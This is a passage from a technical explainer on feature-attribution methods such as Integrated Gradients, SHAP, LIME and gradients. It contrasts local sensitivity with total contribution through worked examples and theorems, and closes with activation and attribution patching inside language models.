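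The inputs (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) all lie in the same linear region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But Integrated Gradients gives x₂ the higher score at (1.5, 1.5), gives both features the same score at (2, 2), and gives x₁ the higher score at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at the first two inputs counter-intuitive.

The function itself is strange. Its output at (1, 1) is 4, and the slightest increase in x₁ alone drops it to 0. Integrated Gradients never meets this drop, because its path runs along the diagonal. One might suspect that the odd scores come from the odd function, but they don't. The function

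x₁ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1)

has no jumps and gives the same slopes and the same scores at all three inputs. It is also additive, so there is no joint effect to divide. At (1.5, 1.5), the part that depends on x₁ is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the part that depends on x₂ is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Any method that meets Taimeskhanov and Garreau's three conditions has to give these numbers relative to zero.

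The continuous function could represent a bill from two suppliers. The first charges $1 for the first kilogram and $3 for each additional one, while the second charges $3 for the first kilogram and $1 for each additional one. Ordering 1.5 kg from each costs $2.50 from the first supplier and $3.50 from the second. Ordering 4 kg from each costs $10 and $6. In both cases, the next kilogram would cost $3 from the first supplier and $1 from the second. The Integrated Gradients scores are the amounts each supplier charges for the order, which would not seem counter-intuitive on a bill.

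The scores are correct as totals, but they would be wrong for a method meant to show where the next kilogram is cheaper. The theorem is sound, but it counts against using one score for both purposes, not against using contribution scores to measure contributions.

Critics of gradients have made the reverse mistake of judging a sensitivity score as if it measured contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues object that gradients break an axiom they call "sensitivity", which they think every attribution method should satisfy. The name is misleading, because the axiom is about contributions. It requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient breaks this axiom when it is zero on a saturated model, but zero correctly measures the effect of a small change there.

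The opposite rule would give a score of zero to any feature that has no effect anywhere near the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that no complete method can follow this rule. Their proof uses a model with two features that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, with a baseline where both features are negative. At an input where x₁ is well above 0, small changes to either feature don't change the output, so the rule requires both scores to be zero. But the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. This conflict doesn't depend on counting parameters.

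### When contributions do no better than guessing

A feature's contribution might still be good evidence about the model's sensitivity to it, even when the two cannot be equal. For example, people may infer from a positive SHAP value that raising the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) examines how far such inferences can be trusted.

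The paper treats the inference as a test with two possible answers. Given the scores for an input, a person has to say whether the output rises or falls as a particular feature increases within a fixed neighbourhood of that input. The test's *true-positive rate* is how often it says "rising" when the output does rise, and its *true-negative rate* is how often it says "falling" when the output does fall. (The paper calls the true-positive rate "sensitivity", a medical term unrelated to local sensitivity.) A person who ignores the scores and says "rising" 70% of the time gets rates of 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to 100% whatever odds the guesser uses, so a test is useful only if its rates add up to more than that.

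The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, relative to one baseline input or to a distribution of them.
2. The method is linear. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method in effect scores each function separately.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood leaves its behaviour outside open. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
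4. The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood.

These premises imply that no test based on the scores can guarantee rates that add up to more than 100%. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both meet the first two.

One feature is enough to illustrate the argument, with an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1. The function x² rises throughout the neighbourhood, while 4x − 3x² falls. Both still climb by 1 from baseline to input, which is possible because premise 3 allows them to bend freely between 0 and 0.9. By premises 1 and 2, x therefore gets a score of 1 from both. If a test returns "rising" with probability p for a score of 1, it is right about x² with probability p and about 4x − 3x² with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 100%, the same as for a guess.

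The inference can hold if we drop a premise. If the baseline is 0.95, which is inside the neighbourhood, and the output is known either to rise or to fall throughout the neighbourhood, the sign of the contribution gives the direction. The sign also gives the direction for any baseline below the input if the model is known to be linear.

Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed if the neighbourhood is small enough. The required size depends on the curvature. The slope of 4x − 3x² is −2 at x = 1 and changes by 6 per unit, so it stays negative for any step smaller than a third. Beyond that, the gradient can mislead too. If x falls from 1 to 0.2, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 1.6, but the output falls by 0.32.

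The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that models with the same scores and opposite behaviour exist, and leaves open how often anyone will meet them. That depends on which models are likely to occur. Take the functions

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

at x = 1. Relative to a baseline of 0, the contribution of x is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1. The two have opposite signs whenever a lies between 1/n and 1. With a = ½ and n = 4, the contribution is −½, although the slope is +1 and raising x would raise the output. If n is 4 and a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction 37.5% of the time. If a is always above 1, it never does.

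A feature's contribution can change sign when the data changes, even if the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² at the input (16, 4), where the slope for x₂ is −8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, x₂² averages 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both cases, a person who wants a higher output should lower x₂, which is clear from the slope but not from the Shapley values.

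SHAP values of zero are also weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, even when they are zero for every case in the dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) presents small functions of two features, found by linear programming, that depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every input in the data. Linear programming can find them because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs, so requiring every score to be zero gives a set of linear equations in those outputs. In these examples, the scores are no longer all zero once they are also calculated for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data.

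### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested scores on networks that were not designed as hard cases, some trained on tabular data and others on images. They compared the scores' true-positive and true-negative rates with those of random guessing.

On the images, every method performed close to chance, and gradients did no better than the rest. This is consistent with the theorem favouring gradients, which guarantees success only very near the input. Smilkov and colleagues found that faint noise can change a pixel's derivative markedly, so a neighbourhood that looks tiny to a person may contain many changes of slope. The image results are a good reason not to use a raw gradient to predict the effect of a visible edit, but they don't support using contributions instead, since these also failed.

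### What a gradient says about other inputs

By definition, the gradient at x gives the model's slope at x, but it doesn't necessarily describe the rest of the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation reveals about a model by asking how much it narrows down the possible models.

The definition starts with all the models that a person considers possible. Learning the prediction at x rules out every model that gives a different one, and learning the explanation rules out some more. The explanation is *informative* if the models that remain are, as a group, less able to fit random labels at randomly drawn inputs. *Rademacher complexity* is a standard measure of this ability in learning theory. If the remaining models can still fit anything, the person has learned nothing about predictions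 at other inputs.

By this definition, gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes a model that fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of x, so that it has the required gradient at x and the same outputs at all the other sampled inputs. Some differentiable function meets these conditions however small the neighbourhood has to be.

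Even a nearly linear model can have a useless gradient. Compare f(x) = x with

g(x) = x − 0.001·sin(5000(x − 1))

The outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.001, and neither do the contributions of x at x = 1 relative to x = 0. But the slope at x = 1 is +1 for f and −4 for g. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about the whole class of linear functions with small wiggles like this.

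Gradients become informative when the possible models are restricted in certain ways. For linear functions, the prediction and the gradient at one input determine the model. For other smooth functions, there must be a limit on how fast the gradient changes as well as on its size. Polynomials meet these conditions if their degree and coefficients are bounded, but not if their degree is unlimited.

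Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it looks at a much larger part of the input space. Apart from the model's average output, the SHAP values at x depend only on outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put each other input in its own tiny leaf, which contains none of these inputs, and give it any output. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP calculates the contributions exactly but they don't help predict the model's output for the next case. SHAP becomes informative when tree depth has a fixed limit.

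Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is unfair to judge an explanation of one prediction by what can be learned from it about others. They answer that every practical method probes the model at other inputs, and that no formal framework could judge explanations kept in isolation from each other. This is a good answer for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats people in general, but it is less convincing for the investor, who asked where $115,000 came from and got a correct account of it. The definition is also all-or-nothing, so an explanation that rules out almost nothing can count as informative. They name measuring the amount of information as the obvious next step.

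### Ways round the results

The simplest option is to report both scores. Integrated Gradients already computes the gradient at dozens of points, so adding the gradient at the input takes very little extra computation. For 4x − 3x² at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, a reader would see a contribution of 1 beside a slope of −2, and would not conclude from the positive contribution that raising x would increase the output.

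Some researchers want to report a different second number. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, separates a feature's influence relative to a baseline from its importance, meaning how much changing the feature *could* change the output. The paper also measures how favourable the feature's current value is. If x can range from 0 to 1, the output of 4x − 3x² can range from 0 to 4/3, so the present output of 1 is three quarters of the way up. For x² and 2x − x², the range is 0 to 1, so the present output is at the top. The favourability measure therefore shows that x is past its best value in 4x − 3x², but it doesn't distinguish x² from 2x − x², so it doesn't replace the slope.

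*φ-Table* (2025) does something similar for a whole dataset. It ranks features by average absolute SHAP value and gives each one a signed coefficient, with a confidence interval, from a simple linear model. In 100 runs on synthetic data, the signs were right for every feature with a linear effect, while many other highly ranked features had no clear direction. A feature that raises the output at both ends of its range should have no clear direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a test on the internal features of a language model, also concludes that importance and direction need separate evaluation. Reports that give both scores still need to state their baseline and units, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

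Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to *add scores for the bias terms*. Their "full-gradients" consist of the gradient and a separate score for each bias term in their identity for ReLU networks. In the continuous function with the two suppliers' prices, the features' slopes are 3 and 1, and the two biases inside the max terms get scores of −2 and +2. These four numbers are the same at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), as weak dependence requires. They also recover the output. At (4, 4), the slopes times the values give 12 + 4 and the bias scores cancel, so the total is 16.

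The theorem doesn't rule this out because there are now more scores than features. For the suppliers, it's obvious which bias belongs to which feature, and adding −2 to 12 and +2 to 4 gives back the contributions of 10 and 6. But a deep network can have a great many biases, each belonging to an internal unit that may respond to thousands of pixels. To draw a heatmap, Srinivas and Fleuret have to merge the scores into one number per pixel, and they acknowledge that the theorem also applies to the merged map, which they call FullGrad.

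Merging FullGrad's full list of scores into a heatmap always loses at least one of the list's two properties, but FullGrad still did well in the paper's experiments. Blacking out the pixels that each method scored lowest changed the class score least for FullGrad. The best way of merging the scores depended on the test, though. For turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a version that kept the signs of the scores worked better than the standard version, which drops them.

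Another option is to restrict the model. If the model is additive, an analyst can plot one curve per feature and read the contribution from its height and the sensitivity from its steepness. If the model's curvature has a known limit, the inequality for L and d shows how far a contribution can be trusted as a guide to the slope. Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers with low curvature and high accuracy, so limiting curvature need not ruin performance.

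They also suggest attaching a guarantee to the explanation without changing the model. The developer would report the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. For 4x − 3x² at x = 1, the developer could report a slope of −2, a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 6, and the reader could work out that the slope stays between −2.6 and −1.4 for x from 0.9 to 1.1. They prove that gradients with this kind of guarantee are informative about any differentiable model whose gradients are bounded in size. Establishing the guarantee may be harder than computing the gradient.

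The last option is to *query the model directly*. At x = 1.1, the three functions in the first table give 1.21, 0.99 and 0.77. One extra run of each model shows what a 10% increase does, and no theorem about scores affects the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then evaluating it repeatedly near the input. Thousands of evaluations take very little computing time for a small network but can take a lot for a slow simulation.

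This works very well for a specific question about a specific change, but less well for claims about everything in a neighbourhood, because random samples can miss rare behaviour. If a model fails in one ten-thousandth of the neighbourhood, 20,000 random samples will all miss the failure about 14% of the time.

Outsiders who don't trust the company that runs the model have a harder task. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who can see only predictions and the explanations supplied with them. When there are many features, checking that the explanations are consistent with the model can take an impractically large number of queries. *XAudit* (2022) finds that honest explanations can make auditing easier. An auditor needs only one query to learn whether a linear classifier uses a certain feature, if the answer comes with a counterfactual,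 the closest input that the classifier would treat differently. That input lies in the direction of the weights, so it differs from the original in exactly the features the classifier uses.

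## Which question common explanation tools answer

Most people who want to explain a prediction install a tool such as LIME or SHAP and read the scores it returns. An easy way to find out whether those scores measure sensitivity or contribution is to run the tool on a linear model, where anyone can work out both answers by hand. For the investor with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the common tools return the following:

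| Tool | Score for a linear model | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Weight | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME, if "off" means zero | Weight × value | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| SHAP, compared with a dataset of clients who average $99,000 and $200 | Weight × (value − mean) | $1,050 | $8,000 |

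KernelSHAP, the SHAP tool that works on any model, estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds random noise to every feature. Ordinary LIME can switch features off in several ways, and its scores depend on which one it uses.

### Adding noise and switching features off

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains why the tools fall into these groups. It proves that eight popular tools are all equivalent to one procedure: make altered copies of the input, fit a linear function to the model's behaviour on the copies, and report the function's coefficients.

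SmoothGrad and C-LIME add noise ξ to each feature, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. The other tools multiply features by ξ. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion give each feature a ξ of 0 or 1, which sets it to zero or leaves it unchanged. Integrated Gradients multiplies all the features by the same ξ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole input towards zero. Gradient × input is the limiting case as ξ approaches 1.

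The fitted function takes ξ as its input, not the altered feature. For one feature of a linear model, the two kinds of copy give

w(x + ξ) = wx + w · ξ

w(x · ξ) = (wx) · ξ

so the coefficient of ξ is w in the first line and wx in the second. When a tool adds noise, one unit of ξ is one more dollar in the investment. When it multiplies, raising ξ from 0 to 1 brings in the whole $100,000. Han and colleagues point out that the multiplication alone doesn't cause the difference. If the fitted function received the altered feature x · ξ, its coefficient would be w again, and Integrated Gradients would lose its final multiplication by the input.

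They checked this on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 records of countries' health, economic and population figures from 2000 to 2015, and the models predict life expectancy from 20 features. The second, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, each described by 24 features, and the models predict whether an applicant made payments without falling 90 days behind. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 random test cases.

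For the linear regression on life expectancy, the gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. The logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results. A neural network has no single list of weights to compare with, but its explanations formed the same two clusters.

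Their advice is less convincing. They propose that a good tool should recover the model when the model is linear, so for continuous features they recommend the tools that return weights. But the weights are the right target only for someone who asks how the prediction changes when a feature changes. An investor who wanted to know where the $115,000 came from would get the weights, 1.05 and 10, instead of the amount each feature contributed.

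A better guide is their proof that if a linear explanation fits a model closely in one neighbourhood of the input, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over all inputs. A person therefore has to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a tool.

### LIME on photographs

LIME makes altered copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For photographs, it first divides the image into patches of similar colour. It then makes 1,000 copies by default, keeping or painting over each patch at random with equal probability. The linear function's inputs record only which patches were kept.

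Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out where the coefficients settle when there are many copies. For a linear model, the coefficient of patch j is

βⱼ = Σ wᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in the patch

where wᵤ is a pixel's weight, xᵤ its value and rᵤ the value of the replacement colour at that pixel. This is the total contribution of the patch, with the replacement colour as the baseline. If LIME paints patches black, rᵤ is zero and the coefficient is the sum of weight × pixel value. In one test, they used a handwritten digit and a linear model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. The patch in that corner contained only blank pixels and got a coefficient of zero, although the model was most sensitive there.

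By default, LIME replaces each patch of an image with the patch's average colour rather than black, so the baseline is a blurred version of the same image. Suppose a model measures only the total brightness of an image, giving every pixel the same weight. The differences from a patch's average add up to zero, so replacing the patch leaves the model's output unchanged, and every patch gets a coefficient of zero. With a black replacement, bright patches would get high scores. Neither result is a mistake, but someone who sees only the heatmap of zeros could conclude that the model ignores the image.

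For nonlinear models, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the change in output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a complete shape and 0 otherwise, and LIME tests it on copies of the image with some patches painted black. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the shape spans p patches and all copies have about equal weight, each of those patches gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With two patches, each gets about a half, which matches the Shapley value. With three, each gets about a quarter, for a total of about three quarters, while the Shapley value gives each a third.

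They also compared LIME with Integrated Gradients summed over each patch, using 1,000 images for each of several networks. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both methods' top five divided by the number in either top five. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception V3, a much deeper network. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five, and random choice would give about 0.05. LIME on images is therefore related to Integrated Gradients, but for deep networks the two often highlight different patches.

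### LIME on tables

An income or a blood test result has no obvious neutral value to replace it with, so LIME's default for tables is to divide each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of cases. To make an altered copy of a case, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it. The fitted function's input for that feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise, so the feature's coefficient describes a range, such as "between $50,000 and $100,000".

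Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, first analysed a simplified version of this procedure. They found that for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's slope. LIME therefore resembles a gradient method, except that the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes are equal in size, the coefficients at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1.

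The constant also depends on the *bandwidth*, the setting that determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original. Lowering the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 reduced the second feature's coefficient to about zero. In this version, the weighted copies centre on a point between the average case and the input, and a smaller bandwidth moves that point closer to the input. At 0.53 the point is in the middle of the input's bin. The copies inside the bin then have the same average value as those outside, so the fitted coefficient is about zero.

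The default version works differently, and the same researchers give its formula in a longer paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For a linear model, they show that

coefficient = slope × (mean of the input's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The means are those of the values that LIME draws from each bin. With p bins, the formula can also take the form

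coefficient = p/(p − 1) × slope × (mean of the input's bin − average of all the bins' means)

Since the bins hold equal numbers of cases, the average of their means is roughly the feature's overall mean. Garreau and von Luxburg note that KernelSHAP gives slope × (value − mean) for the same model. So LIME's default coefficient is roughly a SHAP value with the bin's mean in place of the actual value, multiplied by 4/3 when there are four bins. In a linear model, the bandwidth doesn't affect this coefficient.

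Suppose the clients' holdings in the first investment are spread evenly between $0 and $200,000. The local sensitivity is 1.05 for all of them, but the other scores vary:

| Amount invested | SHAP value | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | −$42,000 | −$35,000 | −$52,500 |
| $99,000 | −$1,050 | −$35,000 | $0 |
| $101,000 | +$1,050 | +$35,000 | $0 |
| $190,000 | +$94,500 | +$105,000 | +$105,000 |

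With four bins, the boundary between the second and third is $100,000, so the score jumps by $70,000 when a client goes from $99,000 to $101,000. With five bins, everyone between $80,000 and $120,000 gets zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. They object that a setting should not be able to erase a meaningful feature. Zero is the correct contribution relative to the average client for someone with exactly $100,000, but at $120,000 the correct contribution is $21,000 and the five-bin score is still zero.

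The default coefficients rank features by slope only if the difference in brackets is the same size for every feature, as when all the features have the same distribution and the input falls in the same bin of each. If a user turns binning off and LIME works with the raw values of nearby copies, the coefficients are close to the values that gradient methods give. Some implementations, including the software package iml, never use bins. Two analysts can therefore both report "LIME coefficients" for the same loan application even though one measured contributions and the other measured sensitivities.

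For nonlinear models too, any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model's outputs for them differ. Changing the bandwidth can also change the sign of a feature's coefficient, as Garreau and von Luxburg found on a dataset of wines.

### Credit for features that are not in use

The default copies come from each feature's whole range, so they are local only in that LIME gives less weight to copies with many features in different bins. SHAP, too, usually compares an input with cases from the whole dataset. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, show what this does in a model that switches between two formulas:

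f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0

f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

Each feature is drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the model never uses x₅. When x₆ is negative, changing x₃ or x₄ does not affect the output. The Shapley value still gives them credit because its calculation includes subsets of features that leave out x₆. In those subsets, x₆ takes values from the dataset, and the model uses the other formula for the half that are positive.

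The exact values are easy to calculate here. With x₆ negative, each active feature gets ¾ of its value and each idle one gets ¼ of its value. Take x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.4, x₃ = 0.8, x₄ = −0.4 and x₆ = −0.5, where the output is 0.6:

| Feature | Shapley value | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.15 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.30 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.20 | 0 |
| x₄ | −0.10 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.6, the difference between the prediction and the average output of zero, but x₃ ranks above x₁ even though the model doesn't use x₃.

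Amoukou and Brunel treat the credit given to such features as a failure and call the features irrelevant, meaning that they have no coefficient in the region where the input lies. The model does use x₃ in the other half of its inputs, whereas x₅, which it never uses, gets a Shapley value of zero. The credit for x₃ also depends on the baseline, and x₃ gets none if the investigator compares the input with a single case where x₆ is also negative. The SHAP value correctly gives x₃'s share of the difference between this prediction and an average over both formulas, but most people who read "contribution to this prediction" will not have that comparison in mind.

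LIME does worse on this model. If all copies have equal weight, the formula from Garreau and von Luxburg makes each coefficient proportional to the average output over copies in the feature's bin minus the average over all copies. Half of those copies have a positive x₆ and half have a negative one, so x₁ and x₃ get equal scores for equal values. A tool that can't distinguish active from idle features should fill the top two places correctly half the time. Amoukou and Brunel measured 53% for LIME over 50 runs.

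The 41% measured for Shapley values is harder to explain. With weights of ¾ and ¼, exact Shapley values should put active features in about 80% of the top two places, so something besides the definition, perhaps the way the experiment estimated the values, probably lowered the result. The example still shows that Shapley values credit idle features, but the 41% is weak evidence of how often these features outrank active ones.

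Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups similar cases and reports how much the prediction error rises within a group when a model lacks a feature. It got 97% on the same test. Its scores concern accuracy, so they are neither sensitivities nor contributions to an output.

### A chaotic system with known equations

For a trained network, there is usually no correct answer to compare a tool with. Higgs and colleagues got round this by training a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 equations, a small model of convection from 1963 and a standard example of chaos:

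dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The network takes the current x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. Its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the exact derivatives of the true system and build three references from them without using the network. The first reference is the derivatives themselves. The second puts them into the formula for gradient × input, and the third puts them into the formula for Integrated Gradients, with the mean state as the baseline.

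The comparison covered seven kinds of score at 500 points, with nine scores of each kind per point, one for each pair of the three inputs and three outputs. The gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from gradient × input and LRP, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. One likely reason is that x and y are positive on one wing of the system's butterfly-shaped path and negative on the other, so multiplying a gradient by either one reverses its sign about half the time.

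Ignoring the signs raised the correlation between these groups to as much as 0.35, so a heatmap of absolute values can make the tools look more alike than they are. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the physical reference built to match them, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with those of a mismatched one. The exception was a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Its creators designed it for classification, where people look for evidence in favour of a class, but a forecast also depends on influences that lower it.

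This is stronger evidence than the clusters in the life-expectancy data, because the references come from the physics. Integrated Gradients scored low against the derivatives but agreed closely with the reference for the question it is meant to answer, so the low score does not mean it failed. However, the system has only three inputs, and few real applications have exact equations.

### Tests that favour one kind of score

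Researchers often compare tools by changing the features that each one ranks highest and measuring how far the output moves. The type of change can determine in advance which tool scores better. On the investment model, a *deletion test* might set the top-ranked investment to zero. The output falls by $105,000 if the tool ranked the first investment highest and by $10,000 if it ranked the second highest, so the contribution tool scores better. A *noise test* might instead add or subtract $100. This moves the output by $105 for the first investment and $1,000 for the second, so the gradient scores better.

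Han and colleagues found the same pattern on their trained models. In some tests, they changed the lowest-ranked features, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero on a network that predicted life expectancy, the prediction changed least with the rankings from LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The results were consistent on both datasets and when they changed the highest-ranked features.

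The result also depends on how the test is set up. If the noise is 1% of each amount instead of a fixed $100, the first investment changes the output more than the second does, so the contribution ranking scores better on a noise test. If a deletion test replaces each amount with the typical client's, the output falls by $1,050 for the first investment and $8,000 for the second, and a tool that used zero as its baseline would score worse.

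In the life-expectancy experiment, Han and colleagues rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1, so a country with all its features set to zero would have both the lowest national income and the lowest infant mortality. Nobody would choose this country as a comparison, yet tools scored better on the deletion tests for measuring distance from it.

The experiments that favoured LRP over sensitivity were deletion tests. Amoukou and Brunel also set features to zero when they compared R-LOCO with other tools on real diabetes and Californian housing data. Such tests can show which of two contribution tools is more accurate if both use the test's baseline, but not that contributions are better explanations than gradients.

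Higgs and colleagues point out that the inputs to weather and climate models depend on each other physically, so changing one input alone can produce an atmosphere that could never exist. The model's response to it may reveal little about real forecasts. They suggest changing whole groups of linked variables together. They also question another common test, which scores explanations higher if they stay the same when the input changes slightly. Near a tipping point, a small change in the weather can have a large effect, so a good explanation should change too.

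### When two tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite tool, or did not know how to decide.

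Of the 25 interviewees, 24 knew that the raw numbers from different tools are not comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. This doesn't solve the problem, because sensitivity and contribution can differ in all three. In the investment example, the order reverses even though both tools are right.

Readers can misread the sign of a score in the same way. One interviewee described a loan denial where one tool gave past bankruptcy a positive score and another gave it a negative one. The interviewee considered the prediction trustworthy only with the positive score, but both scores can be correct. Suppose each past bankruptcy raises a model's denial score by 0.2, the average applicant has had 0.1 bankruptcies, and this applicant has had none. The sensitivity is +0.2, but the contribution relative to the average is 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.02, because the applicant's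 clean record lowered the denial score.

Han and colleagues attribute disagreements between tools to their different neighbourhoods and measures of fit. This explains the disagreements in the investor and loan examples, but tools can also make errors, and a few checks help to distinguish errors from these differences in method. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's distance from the other tool's baseline makes the two sets of scores comparable. In a linear model the scores should then match, so any remaining difference is an error. In a nonlinear model, some of the remaining difference may come from curvature or from different ways of dividing joint effects among features.

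Inconsistent results from the same tool can also reveal errors. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so an analyst can run them again and see whether the ranking changes. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the analyst can also check that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. LIME has no such check. Repeated runs of LIME also use the same bins, so the analyst would need to change the number of bins to see their effect.

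Even a score that passes all these checks describes only the model. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations agreed least with the physics in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow quickly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities.

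## Sensitivity and contribution inside language models

Researchers ask the same two questions about the internal parts of a language model. The model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called its *logit*. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate numbers. A *neuron* is a unit that produces one of these numbers, and the number it produces on a given text is its *activation*. An *attention head* is a larger part that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

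For both local sensitivity and total contribution, the activation now takes the place of the input value, and the baseline is another activation.

Many researchers think single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any one text. Each entry is a *learned feature*, which ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas. Unlike the investor's two sums, which are inputs, a learned feature is part of the model's calculation.

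### Activation patching

*Activation patching* measures a part's contribution by replacing its activation. It needs two prompts, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country and one that asks for Beijing's:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record how far the logit for "Spain" exceeds the logit for "China".
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value stored in step 1, and let everything after it recompute.
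4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3.

If "Spain" leads by 4 in step 2 and by 1.5 in step 3, the part contributed 2.5 relative to the Beijing prompt. This method is occlusion with the part's activation on the Beijing prompt as the baseline. The model produces that activation on some text, which may not be true of a baseline of zero.

The second prompt also determines what the score measures. A part that recognises city names may contribute nothing here, because both prompts contain one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the second prompt swaps in a random name, the scores describe how the model prefers Mary to a random person, not how it prefers her to John.

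Patching every part takes one run per part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

### A cheaper estimate and what it misses

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a part has activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on the other prompt, and M is the output, then

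estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

This is gradient × input applied inside the model, with a more sensible baseline than zero. It assumes that the slope stays constant from a to a′.

Saturation breaks that assumption. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. With two tokens, each token's weight is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. Suppose one token's score is 6 higher than the other's on the actual prompt and 2 lower on the other prompt, and the output rises one-for-one with that token's weight. Patching moves the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02, which makes a part that carries most of the effect look almost irrelevant.

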